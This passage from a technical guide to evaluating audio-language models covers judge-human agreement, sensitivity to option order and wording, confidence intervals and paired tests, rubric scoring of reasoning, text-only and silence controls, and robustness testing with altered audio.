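The GPT-4o judge is reliable at both ends of the scale but poor in the middle. When it gave a 3, a person would usually have given a 4 or a 5. Across all 197 answers, the judge's average score was 2.9 and the human average was 3.2. Converting the scores to pass or fail helps only if the pass mark is well chosen. The judge and people agree on 87% of the answers with a pass mark of 3, but on only 72% with a pass mark of 4.

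Judges also differ in how closely they agree with human scores. *AHELM* measures this with weighted kappa, which allows for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses. GPT-4o reached 83.8%, Claude 4 Sonnet 76.8% and Llama-3.1-8B 51.2%. Only one person scored each answer, so the results don't show how often two people would have disagreed. GPT-4o was also judging systems built on GPT-4o, and *AHELM* acknowledges that judges may favour their own output or longer answers. Before relying on a judge, a tester should have at least two people mark a sample of the answers from their own test.

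### Changing the wording and the order of the options

López and colleagues kept every recording the same and changed only the text. They tested four models on MMAU test-mini (the revised version), MMAR and MMSU, in five ways:

- They put the four options in all 24 possible orders.
- They reworded the question, producing seven versions including the original.
- They reworded only the correct answer, again in seven versions.
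- They reworded only the wrong options, in seven versions.
- They mixed these changes, applying each with a probability of one half, and ran seven versions of the result.

Two language models wrote the new wordings, and the team checked 620 of them by hand and found that all had kept their meaning. On MMAU, the lowest and highest accuracy for each model were:

| Change | Audio Flamingo 2 | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio-7B |
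|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 57.3–63.0% | 71.4–74.0% | 65.3–70.6% | 58.9–71.1% |
| Question reworded | 61.6–63.0% | 71.7–74.1% | 65.5–67.6% | 67.6–71.1% |
| Correct answer reworded | 63.0–78.2% | 72.7–85.5% | 59.1–68.5% | 69.1–86.0% |
| Wrong options reworded | 27.1–63.0% | 46.4–73.3% | 52.0–66.0% | 42.1–71.1% |
| Mixed changes | 53.7–63.0% | 67.5–73.3% | 62.2–66.0% | 61.5–71.1% |

Rewording the question had little effect. Reordering the answer options affected Kimi-Audio the most. It scored 71.1% with the published order, its best result in any of the 24 orders, and averaged 63.8% across all 24. The study doesn't establish why, but Kimi-Audio may have been trained on the published questions, or it may tend to pick certain letters.

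The large swings came from rewording the options, and the change in length probably explains much of the effect. The new options averaged 6.1 words, up from 4.3. Average accuracy rose for three of the four models when only the correct answer was longer, and fell for all four when only the wrong options were longer. On the same recordings, Audio Flamingo 2 averaged 70.1% in the first case and 42.7% in the second.

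López and colleagues then counted how often each model picked the longest option. That option was correct 45.05% of the time, so a model that always answered correctly would pick it that often. Audio Flamingo 2 (52.38%), Audio Flamingo 3 (50.31%) and Kimi-Audio (50.23%) picked it more often, which suggests a bias toward long options. Qwen2.5-Omni picked it 42.51% of the time, so its overall rate gives no sign of this bias. The questions themselves are also flawed, because someone who always chose the longest option would score 45% without hearing anything.

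To measure this instability, the team propose the correctness rate (CoR), which credits a model for a question only if it answers every version correctly. This is the same as worst-case accuracy, except that the versions differ in their text rather than their sound. Under the mixed changes on MMAU, Kimi-Audio had a slightly higher average accuracy than Qwen2.5-Omni (64.6% against 63.4%) but a lower CoR (32% against 35%). Audio Flamingo 3 had an average of 69.7% and a CoR of 45%. Adding versions can lower the CoR but never raise it, so a rate from seven versions is not comparable with one from 24.

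For MMAU, by contrast, Sakshi and colleagues shuffled the options five times and marked only the option the model chose most often. Suppose a model has an independent 60% chance of answering a question correctly in each order. It will be right in all five orders only 8% of the time, but it will be right in at least three 68% of the time, so the vote raises its score.

Voting fairly represents a product that asks the model five times and takes a vote. For a voice assistant that answers once, the average over the five orders is a better estimate, and the CoR measures how much the answer depends on the order. A voted score shouldn't be ranked against scores from single runs.

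### Attaching an uncertainty

The earlier margins of error for MMAR and MMAU rest on the standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary with a different sample of questions. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error and the 95% confidence interval as

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad p\pm1.96\times\text{SE}$$

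where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions. At 75% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points, and the interval is plus or minus 2.7 points. MMAU test-mini has 333 questions each on sound and speech, and 334 on music. At 75% on 333 questions the interval widens to plus or minus 4.7 points. A model that scores 78% on sound and 73% on speech may therefore be equally good at both.

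The formula doesn't work well for very small categories. For nine right answers out of 11, it gives an interval from 59% to 105%. The Wilson interval stays within possible values, running from 52% to 95%. It is one of the methods in *evalci*, a free software library for comparing evaluations (Chandrahas, 2026).

Repeating the test at a temperature above 0 reduces the noise from randomness in the model's replies. The tester should average the repeats for each question before calculating the standard error. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two attempts per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

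Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If a model used to get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time, it always answers correctly at temperature 0, and if it used to get the question right 40% of the time, it always gets it wrong. The result is easier to reproduce, but the variance between questions triples in Miller's example, and repeated attempts can no longer reduce the noise. The model should be tested at the temperature at which people will use it.

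If 1,000 questions are each run in five option orders, the 5,000 answers are not independent. Treating them as independent would shrink the interval at 75% accuracy from 2.7 points to 1.2, even if the model gave the same answer in every order and the extra runs added no information. The same problem arises when several questions share a recording. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling each question together with all its rewordings. It also cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

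None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in the answer key or a script that parses replies incorrectly. Adding more questions of the same kind would not remove those errors.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A scores 75% and model B 72% on the same 1,000 questions. Someone who has only the two scores must treat them as separate samples and combine their standard errors:

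$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}\approx2.0\text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 6.9 points, so the two models could be equally good. But the models answered the same questions, and many of those questions were easy or hard for both. A paired test removes this shared difficulty by comparing the models question by question. Here are two invented sets of results that produce the same scores:

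| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 690 | 560 |
| Only A right | 60 | 190 |
| Only B right | 30 | 160 |
| Both wrong | 220 | 90 |
| A's accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| B's accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| 95% interval for the difference | 1.1 to 4.9 points | −0.7 to 6.7 points |

McNemar's test uses only the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. If the models were equally good, each would win about half of them. In its usual large-sample form, with *b* wins for A and *c* for B, the test calculates

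$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

In case 1 this is 29²/90, or 9.3. A gap at least that large would occur about once in 450 tests of equally good models (*p* ≈ 0.002). In case 2 it is 29²/350, or 2.4, which would occur about once in eight tests (*p* ≈ 0.12). A leads by 30 questions in both cases, but the evidence is strong only in case 1. Chandrahas's library switches to an exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. The same test can compare one model's answers before and after a change to the sound.

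A leaderboard also involves many comparisons, so some gaps will look convincing by chance. Chandrahas re-examined nine text models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and corrected for comparing all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were no longer statistically significant. He had only the overall scores, so he couldn't run a paired test, which might have confirmed some of the three. MMAR has a fourteenth as many questions, so gaps of that size between its top systems are even less reliable.

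### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can choose the right option through faulty reasoning, and an accuracy score does not show this. *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge* tries to address the problem with MMAR-Rubrics, which scores the written reasoning that comes before the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the human-written explanation for each MMAR question into five criteria. GPT-4o then judges whether the model's reasoning meets each criterion and gives a short justification. The score for a question is the share of criteria met, or zero if the final answer is wrong.

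One of the organisers' examples uses the question about the depth of a well. The model chose the correct range, 200–300 metres, so it would get full marks for accuracy. But it estimated the delay at 2 to 2.5 seconds when the actual delay is eight, and it ignored the time the object takes to fall. It multiplied the delay by the speed of sound and halved the result, which gives 340 to 425 metres, outside the range it chose. The reasoning met two of the five criteria and scored 0.4. That seems generous, but it reflects the model's performance much better than full marks would.

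The organisers compared this method with asking a judge for a single overall score from 1 to 5. Three judges agreed somewhat more when they used the five criteria (0.79 against 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). The organisers also used 50 pairs of explanations for which people had chosen the better one. MMAR-Rubrics gave the chosen explanation a higher score in 17 pairs, a lower score in two and the same score in 31. For the single overall score, the counts were 15, eight and 27.

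The challenge attracted 156 teams. Fourteen reached the final ranking for single models, and 16 reached the final ranking for agents. Because wrong answers score zero, the rubric score mixes accuracy with the quality of reasoning. *Audio-Cogito* (2026) introduces the correct reasoning score, which divides the rubric score by accuracy to give the average reasoning score on correct answers alone.

| System | Accuracy | Rubric score | Reasoning score on correct answers |
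|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, 1st | 76.9% | 69.8% | 91% |
| Agent, 2nd | 77.4% | 66.2% | 86% |
| Agent, 3rd | 75.1% | 66.1% | 88% |
| Agent, 9th | 77.1% | 60.3% | 78% |
| Single model, 1st | 74.0% | 65.3% | 88% |
| Single model, 2nd | 71.0% | 62.6% | 88% |
| Single model, 3rd | 71.7% | 62.2% | 87% |

The ninth-placed agent answered slightly more questions correctly than the winner, so its poor ranking comes entirely from its explanations. The organisers conclude that agents reason more soundly, while single models sometimes guess the right answer. The last column gives little support for this among the leaders, since the top three agents and the top three single models both average 88% for reasoning on correct answers. The agents' higher rubric scores come mostly from getting more questions right.

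The winning agent had more than 40 audio tools and could examine the recording again when its confidence was low. The best single model was trained with two rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The runner-up among single models needed no further training. Its developers increased the weight that Qwen3-Omni gives to the audio part of its input, which suggests that the unmodified model underused the sound. The winning agent's score is still competitive with later results. *Audio-Mind* (2026) reports 66.5% for its own, later agent and 59.6% for Qwen3.5-Omni.

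Li and colleagues object that MMAR-Rubrics depends on commercial models and human-written explanations, which makes it costly to extend and hard to reproduce. Their alternative, ARIA-Rubrics, averages six automatic measures and needs no human-written reasoning. One measure checks whether the sounds a model reports match the recording, and another checks whether each step of the reasoning follows from the one before. ARIA-Rubrics still relies partly on language-model judgements, since a small Qwen model scores how much substance each step contains.

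ARIA-Rubrics can give credit for good reasoning behind a wrong answer, whereas MMAR-Rubrics gives zero. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-Omni described a speaker's accent carefully and reasoned logically, but got the answer wrong because it lacked a fact about Indian English. ARIA-Rubrics rated the reasoning highly. It is therefore more useful for finding out why a model failed. Both methods grade only the explanation a model writes down. To find out whether that explanation produced the answer, a tester would have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

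## Checking that the answers come from the audio

One MMAU item asks the model to identify the source of "the moo sound". The answer, a cow, is clear from the question without the recording. Foo and colleagues cite this item in their April 2026 study as an example of text prior, the extent to which a model can solve a benchmark from its wording and general knowledge alone. They use the term audio reliance for how much a model's accuracy depends on the sound.

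Before altering the recordings, a tester should measure how much the model's answers depend on them. A model that ignored the recordings and answered from the text would look perfectly robust, because changing the sound would not change its answers.

### What each control isolates

In every check, the tester asks the benchmark's questions again with the recording removed or replaced by something less informative, then compares the scores.

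| What replaces the recording | What the comparison isolates | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | What the LALM can answer from the text (the text-only baseline) | The model may decline to answer because there is no recording |
| Nothing, and the text-only parent model answers | What the language model could answer before its audio training | The parent may handle the prompt or answer format differently |
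| Silence | Meant to be the same as no audio, for software that requires a file | Silence changes some answers by itself |
| Pure noise | Whether the model needs the content of the recording | Noise may confuse the model as well as removing the content |
| A recording from another question | The same, but with natural sound | The wrong recording may point to a wrong option |
| A transcript or caption | How much the words, or a description, give away | The transcript or caption may contain mistakes |
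| A fragment of the clip | Whether the evidence sits in one part of the clip | Several fragments give the model several chances to guess |

Noise replaces the whole recording here. Mixing noise into a recording, or masking part of it, is a robustness test.

Comparing the LALM with its parent model helps explain a high text-only baseline. If the parent scores just as well, the LALM is probably relying on the wording of the questions or on general knowledge. If the LALM without audio scores much better than its parent, it probably learned the typical answers to such questions during its audio training.

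### Why silence is a poor stand-in for no audio

A silent file contains no information about the question, but it can stand in for no audio only if models ignore it. Li, Lin and Lee (2025) tested this in *When Silence Matters* by giving LALMs written questions that needed no audio, taken from GSM8K (school arithmetic), ARC-Challenge (science) and MMLU. They then added five seconds of silence, faint noise or an unrelated everyday recording, and counted how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

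On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 79.15% both without audio and with silent audio, but 10.2% of its answers changed, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. On ARC-Challenge, silent audio lowered Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy from 78.8% to 76.3% and changed 15.7% of its answers. Both models used greedy decoding, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes.

Switching from silence to noise changed fewer answers than adding silence did. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on GSM8K, the switch changed 5.7% of answers. The presence of audio seems to matter more than its content. Longer silences also had larger effects, so the result of a silent control depends partly on the length of the file.

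These were text questions, so the size of the effect may differ on audio benchmarks. Still, using silent audio seems acceptable for estimating an average but much riskier for deciding whether a model can answer a particular question without audio. Foo and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the audio out.

### How much eight models can answer without audio

Foo and colleagues tested eight LALMs, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on MMAU test-mini, MMAR and the multiple-choice questions in MMAU-Pro. Each model answered with the full recording and with none, and its text-only parent answered the same questions. The averages were:

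| | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| LALM with audio | 68.6% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| LALM without audio | 44.6% | 34.2% | 36.0% |
| Text-only parent | 37.4% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| Chance, as the team set it | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| Text-prior rate | 65.1% | 60.5% | 72.1% |

The text-prior rate is accuracy without audio divided by accuracy with audio:

$$R_{\text{TP}}=\frac{A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}}}$$

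The study's main result is that models keep 60–72% of their score without the audio. The figure is correct, but it makes the problem look worse than it is, because guessing alone produces part of the score. On questions with four options, a model that scores 50% with audio and 25% without it has a text-prior rate of 50%, even though its score without audio is no better than guessing.

Subtracting the chance level *c* from both scores gives a better measure:

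$$R_{\text{above chance}}=\frac{A_{\text{none}}-c}{A_{\text{full}}-c}$$

On this measure, models keep about 45% of their above-chance accuracy on MMAU, 29% on MMAR and 42% on MMAU-Pro. The MMAR figure is probably still too high, because it falls to about 19% with Ma and colleagues' chance level of 29%. Their rule against questions that people could answer without the audio seems to have helped.

The averages also hide large differences between models. These are the results on MMAU:

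| Model | With audio | Without audio | Text-only parent | Points added by audio | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 75.0% | 60.9% | 45.5% | 14.1 | 72% |
| Qwen3-Omni, Instruct | 77.4% | 56.6% | 50.8% | 20.8 | 60% |
| Qwen3-Omni, Thinking | 76.2% | 55.8% | 38.6% | 20.4 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 74.8% | 48.7% | 45.5% | 26.1 | 48% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 55.9% | 39.6% | 23.0% | 16.3 | 47% |
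| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 63.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% | 25.6 | 34% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.4% | 29.0% | 28.9% | 31.4 | 11% |
| DeSTA-2.5 | 65.2% | 28.1% | 28.4% | 37.1 | 8% |

Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B are both derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and have almost the same MMAU score, but audio adds 14 points for Audio Flamingo 3 and 26 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Part of the difference arises because Audio Flamingo 3 makes fewer errors without audio, so it has fewer to correct. But audio also reduces its error rate proportionally less, by 36% compared with 51% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

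Without audio, Audio Flamingo 3 beats the model it was built from by 15 points on MMAU and 13 on MMAU-Pro, but scores two points lower on MMAR. This pattern is consistent with training on questions similar in style to those in MMAU and MMAU-Pro. Four researchers worked on the model and on both benchmarks, so some resemblance wouldn't be surprising. Such a resemblance is not evidence that the test questions themselves were in the training data.

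Text-only scores can also be too low. The parent models of DeSTA-2.5 and Voxtral scored about 20% on MMAU-Pro, six points below chance. The benchmark has more than 4,000 questions, so bad luck can't explain the gap. The models probably declined to answer or gave replies that the scorer couldn't match to an option.

### Which questions need the recording

Average scores don't show whether a model answers the same questions correctly with and without audio. Foo and colleagues therefore sorted every question by its pair of results. The published averages imply roughly these shares:

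| | With audio | Without audio | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-solvable | right | right | 40% | 26% | 28% |
| Audio-needed | right | wrong | 29% | 30% | 22% |
| Audio-harmful | wrong | right | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Unsolvable | wrong | wrong | 26% | 35% | 42% |

These labels describe one model's results, so the same question can be text-solvable for one model and audio-needed for another. A lucky guess without audio can also make a question look text-solvable, or make the audio look harmful.

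The effect of removing the audio depends heavily on the type of question. On speech questions, accuracy fell by 25 to 28 points on all three benchmarks. On MMAU, it fell by 26 points for environmental sounds and 19 for music. But on MMAU-Pro's 1,047 sound questions, accuracy fell only from 44.5% to 41.6%. On its 625 open-ended questions, scores rose slightly, from 66.0% to 67.9%. Foo and colleagues suggest that the audio is sometimes a distraction there. Another possibility is that the judge, a small Qwen model, gives high marks to fluent, plausible answers whether or not they fit the recording.

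A study of altered audio has to account for the text-only baseline. If noise lowers a typical model's MMAU score from 68.6% to 56.6%, the model has lost 12 points, or about a sixth of its score. But removing the audio completely would lower the score by only 24 points, so the noise has destroyed half of what the recording contributed. On MMAU-Pro's sound questions, audio contributes less than three points on average, so a model could lose all of that benefit and still appear almost unaffected.

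### Whether a fragment of the clip is enough

A model may need the recording but not all of it. Foo and colleagues cut each clip into two, three, four or five equal parts and asked the question again with one part at a time. They report a retention rate, which is the average accuracy on the fragments divided by the accuracy on the whole clip:

$$R_N=\frac{1}{|Q|\,A_{\text{full}}}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}c_{q,k}$$

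Here *Q* is the set of questions, *N* is the number of fragments, and *c* is 1 if the model answers question *q* correctly from fragment *k* and 0 otherwise.

When MMAU clips were cut in half, models kept 86% of their accuracy on speech, 94% on environmental sounds and 98% on music. But these rates, like the text-prior rate, include answers that need no audio. Subtracting the text-only baseline shows how much of the audio's contribution survives:

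| MMAU questions | Whole clip | Half the clip | No audio | Share of the audio's contribution kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.5% | 65% |
| Environmental sound | 72.8% | 68.3% | 47.2% | 82% |
| Music | 65.9% | 64.6% | 47.1% | 93% |

The speech questions in MMAR and MMAU-Pro keep about two thirds of the contribution, almost the same as those in MMAU. This makes sense because half a conversation may leave out the sentence needed to answer the question, whereas five seconds of a song are usually enough to identify its genre and instruments.

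Foo and colleagues make the stronger claim that very few individual questions require the whole clip. They call an audio-needed question fragment-sufficient if the model answers it correctly from at least one fragment, and cross-segment if it answers correctly from none of them. Only 3.0–4.2% of audio-needed questions were cross-segment.

The definition makes that conclusion too easy to reach. Each fragment gives the model another chance to guess. If none of five fragments contained the answer and the model guessed independently each time, the chance of at least one right answer on a four-option question would be

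$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5\approx 76\%$$

Foo and colleagues do not state whether a question counts as fragment-sufficient when the model answers it correctly under any one of the four ways of cutting the clip. If it does, the model gets 14 chances, one per fragment, and independent guessing would succeed at least once 98% of the time, so almost every question would count as fragment-sufficient even if the fragments were useless.

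Real guesses aren't independent, because a model that hears nothing useful will often repeat the answer it gave without audio. For an audio-needed question, that answer was wrong, so luck explains less than 76% or 98%. The published results aren't enough to work out how much less. The 3.0–4.2% figure is best read as a lower bound on the share of questions that need more than one part of the clip.

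The retention rate doesn't settle the matter either, because an answer can depend on a single word in the first half of a clip. The model should then fail on the second half, lowering the average even though one fragment was enough. A better test would repeat the experiment with fragments of unrelated recordings, to measure how often several attempts succeed by luck. It could also require the model to answer correctly from the same fragment with the options in several orders.

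### The claim that MMAU-Pro has few language cues

Kumar and colleagues replaced the recordings in MMAU-Pro with random noise, retested four models, and reached a very different conclusion about the benchmark from Foo and colleagues. Random guessing scores 23.4% on this version of the test.

| Model | Real audio | Noise | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.7% | 47.2% | 84% |
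| Phi-4-Multimodal | 38.7% | 34.9% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 46.1% | 31.3% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 52.2% | 30.6% | 25% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models use the sound, since noise lowered the accuracy of all four. That is right, although Audio Flamingo 3 lost only 4.5 points. They also conclude that MMAU-Pro contains "minimal exploitable language cues", because otherwise noise would have had little effect.

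The second conclusion doesn't follow. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's fall of almost 22 points shows that this model relied on the recordings, but another model might use clues in the questions that Qwen didn't. Audio Flamingo 3 evidently did, since it answered 47.2% correctly when given only noise. One model scoring far above chance without useful audio is enough to show that the benchmark has a substantial text prior.

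The claim is more accurate for general text models. Kumar and colleagues gave five of them only the written questions and options. Their average accuracy was about 36% on MMAU, 34% on MMAR and 37% on the speech benchmark MMSU, but only 27% on MMAU-Pro. Foo and colleagues also found that text-only parents scored closer to chance on MMAU-Pro than on the other two benchmarks they tested. Many of the clues that an ordinary language model could use seem to have been removed from MMAU-Pro. Without audio, LALMs do better than text models, perhaps because they were trained on many similar questions.

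Individual text-only scores need caution, however. The two teams tested two of the same text models on MMAU-Pro and got opposite rankings:

| Text-only model on MMAU-Pro | Kumar and colleagues | Foo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16.3% | 31.2% |

The questions have the same clues in both studies, so the differences must come from how the teams prompted the models, selected the questions or scored the replies. Foo and colleagues scored replies with a script backed by an LLM judge. Kumar and colleagues used another model to match each reply to the option closest in meaning. A text-only score below chance shouldn't count as evidence that a benchmark is free of clues. It is safer to settle on several prompts using other questions, then try them on several models and look at the highest score.

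Kumar and colleagues also had language models rewrite the questions. Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 41.3%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's from 43.4% to 48.6%. The team believes the rewritten questions contained stronger language cues, but the questions may just have been clearer. Running both versions without audio would distinguish these explanations, because added cues should raise the text-only score, while clearer wording should mainly help when the model has the audio.

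### Filtering out questions that text can answer

A benchmark's developers can use the same controls to remove weak questions before they publish. DCASE, an annual challenge on recognising sounds and acoustic scenes, tried this in 2026. DCASE's *Audio-Dependent Question Answering* task uses four-option questions, partly from MMAU, MMAR and MMSU and mostly new. As He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5*, explain, every question had to pass four stages:

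1. Several LALMs answer with silence in place of the recording. The organisers discard the question if more than one of them is right.
2. A language model measures how predictable each option is when the audio is silent. The organisers discard the question if the correct option is the most predictable.
3. A text-only language model answers from the question and options. If it is right, the question goes.
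4. People check twice that the answer is correct for the recording, and that the other options are plausible but wrong.

The second stage uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a piece of text is to a language model. For an option with *n* tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid \text{question},w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. This stage can detect a clue even when the model wouldn't have chosen the correct answer.

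The filter discards some good questions by accident, because even when the wording contains no clue, the correct option has a one-in-four chance of being the most predictable. This loss is acceptable if there are plenty of questions. A bigger problem is that in the remaining questions, the correct answer is never the option with the lowest perplexity. In principle, someone with the same language model could rule that option out and guess among the other three, which would raise the chance of success from 25% to 33%.

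Using silence in the first two stages is another weakness, because silence can change a model's answer to an individual question. These stages may therefore have kept some questions that a model could answer with no audio file.

Nam (2026), in *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors*, tested how well the filter worked. Nam, who took part in the challenge, gave the 1,607 development questions to Qwen3-Omni. It scored 65.9% with the right recording and 30.9% with empty audio. With recordings from other questions, it scored between 27.4% and 29.9%. Some text prior remains, because 30.9% is too far above 25% to be luck on so many questions, but there is much less of it than in the older benchmarks. Foo and colleagues tested the same model, with different prompts:

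| Questions | With audio | Without useful audio | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 77.4% | 56.6% | 60% |
| MMAU-Pro, multiple choice | 59.5% | 43.2% | 51% |
| MMAR | 69.7% | 44.1% | 43% |
| DCASE 2026, development set | 65.9% | 30.9% | about 14% |

The filtered set still has a text-prior rate of 47%, but almost all of that is guessing, so the rate overstates how much of the problem remains.

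Guessing also affects attempts to classify the filtered questions individually. Nam found 402 questions that Qwen3-Omni answered correctly both with the recording and with empty audio, and labelled them easy to answer from text. But if the model had picked at random whenever the audio was empty, about 265 questions would have met the same condition. Repeating the empty-audio test with the options in different orders would remove many of the lucky guesses.

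The final test, ADQA-Bench, has 3,000 questions with hidden answers. Fourteen teams entered 36 systems. The winner, from Chung-Ang University in South Korea, scored 58.3% by combining two LALMs, MOSS-Audio-8B-Thinking and Qwen3-Omni. The university's best small system, with 8 billion parameters, scored 57.3%. The median score was 50.9% and the lowest was 31.9%.

Scores fell by an average of 11.9 points between the development questions and the final test. The organisers designed the final test to be harder, but some teams may also have tuned their systems too closely to the development questions. The drop for an untuned model helps separate these effects. DCASE's results page lists the organisers' Qwen3-Omni baseline at 53.2% on the final test, 9.3 points below its development score. If this figure is right, harder questions account for most of the average drop, but it needs confirmation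 because He and colleagues write that they ran the baselines only on the development set. The two teams that lost about 25 points had used the development set to make design choices, and He and colleagues suspect overfitting.

All 36 systems missed the same 233 questions. He et al. attribute this to weaknesses that the underlying models share, which is plausible because every team built on one of just six LALMs. The misses could also come from reference answers that are wrong despite the checks, or from the filter, which favours questions whose wording points models towards a wrong option. ADQA-Bench has no human score, so it is hard to tell how many of the 233 a good listener would get right.

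Making a model rely more on audio is harder than filtering a benchmark. Nam trained Qwen3-Omni on questions that it could answer only with the right recording, plus a few examples with empty audio and the target answer "Cannot be determined from the audio." Accuracy on the development set rose from 65.9% to 67.3%. The trained model corrected 130 of the original model's errors but missed 108 questions that the original had answered correctly. McNemar's test gives *p* ≈ 0.17, so the improvement may be due to chance. Two repeats with different random seeds did worse than the first run.

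### Separating the words from the rest of the sound

A question that can't be answered without the recording may still require only the words in it. Evaluators can test this by giving a text model a transcript, or a caption for sounds and music, and measuring how many questions it answers correctly.

The caption results on MMAU show why this control also needs a text-only baseline. GPT-4o, given only captions, beat Gemini Pro 1.5. This could mean that MMAU rarely requires more than a rough description of the sound, or that GPT-4o was better at reasoning or at guessing from the options. To distinguish between these explanations, a tester has to run the same language model without captions and measure how much the captions improve its score.

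A low caption score is also ambiguous, because the captioner may have left out something easy to hear. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4o with captions and transcripts scored 9.5% on MMAU-Pro's spatial questions, where random guessing scores 21.2%. Ordinary captions don't indicate whether a sound came from the left or the right. GPT-4o scored 88.2% on the instruction-following questions. Once the spoken instruction is transcribed, those questions mostly test whether a model can follow it.

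Tan and Zhang (2026), in *GlobeAudio*, used transcripts to separate the contribution of the words from that of the rest of the sound. GlobeAudio has 5,637 four-option questions in English, Russian, Chinese, Thai, Bengali and Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. The clips last 20 to 40 seconds and come from YouTube videos such as street interviews, podcasts and lectures. Native speakers wrote the questions and tried to make them depend on tone, context or cultural knowledge as well as the words. Tan and Zhang tested Qwen3-Omni-Flash in three conditions:

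| What the model received | Accuracy | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 47.2% | 22.2 points above chance |
| Question, options and transcript | 63.4% | 16.2 points |
| Question, options and audio | 72.1% | 8.7 points |

The model's score fell by almost 25 points without audio or a transcript, which Tan and Zhang treat as evidence that shortcuts are not enough for a good score. They are right, but the model still kept 47% of its above-chance accuracy, about as much as the average LALM keeps on MMAU. Careful writing by native speakers did not remove the text prior. Applying a filter like DCASE's to GlobeAudio might help.

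The transcript provided about two thirds of the improvement that the audio did. Tan and Zhang attribute the remaining 8.7 points to tone of voice and other qualities of the sound. Transcription errors could account for some of this gap, because wrong or missing words would also lower the transcript score.

Their comparison of Gemini 3.1 Pro with a cascade of Whisper and the same Gemini model helps here.

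| Language | Gemini with audio | Gemini with Whisper transcript | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 85.8% | 70.5% | 15.3 points |
| Chinese | 70.3% | 56.8% | 13.5 points |
| Thai | 81.6% | 71.8% | 9.8 points |
| Russian | 90.0% | 80.8% | 9.2 points |
| English | 78.3% | 69.8% | 8.5 points |
| Singlish | 90.1% | 82.5% | 7.6 points |

The large gap for Bengali may come partly from poor transcripts, since recognisers have much less online Bengali data to learn from. But the gap is still 8.5 points for English, one of the languages recognisers handle best. This suggests that Gemini uses something in the recordings that the transcripts leave out, unlike the small models in Billa's tests, which gained little from hearing a voice directly. Repeating the comparison with English transcripts corrected by people would show how much of the gap comes from the voice and other sounds.

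## Repeating the test with altered audio

Once testers know how much a model's answers depend on the recordings, they can alter the recordings and see which answers change. They keep the questions, the order of the options, the prompt and the decoding settings the same, so if the model answers differently, the cause is the altered audio or, at a temperature above 0, random sampling.

### The procedure

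1. Choose a change and write down exactly what it is, such as "recorded rain, mixed in at 0 dB". Remove questions whose answers depend on whatever the change affects.
2. Choose several strengths, from a change that listeners barely notice to one that makes the questions hard for them.
3. Make the altered files once and give the same files to every model.
4. Ask people to answer a sample of the questions from the altered recordings.
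5. Run the model on the original recordings, on each altered set and with no audio.
6. Compare the answers question by question.

Noise is random, so two files with the same type and level of noise can hide different words. Repeating the test with new noise shows how much the result depends on the particular noise used. *EchoDistill* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in its tests of a method for training LALMs to cope with noise. It compared two trained models on 600 clips and drew new noise twice. One model led by 1.0 points the first time and 1.3 the second, so changing the noise made little difference to this comparison.

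The listeners in step 4 should not have heard the originals, because they could then fill in the gaps from memory. If they answer all of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that the change has spoiled no more than about 3% of the questions. If they start to get answers wrong, the questions no longer have a fair answer at that strength of alteration, and a model shouldn't lose marks for missing them.

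### Accuracy, accuracy retained and flips

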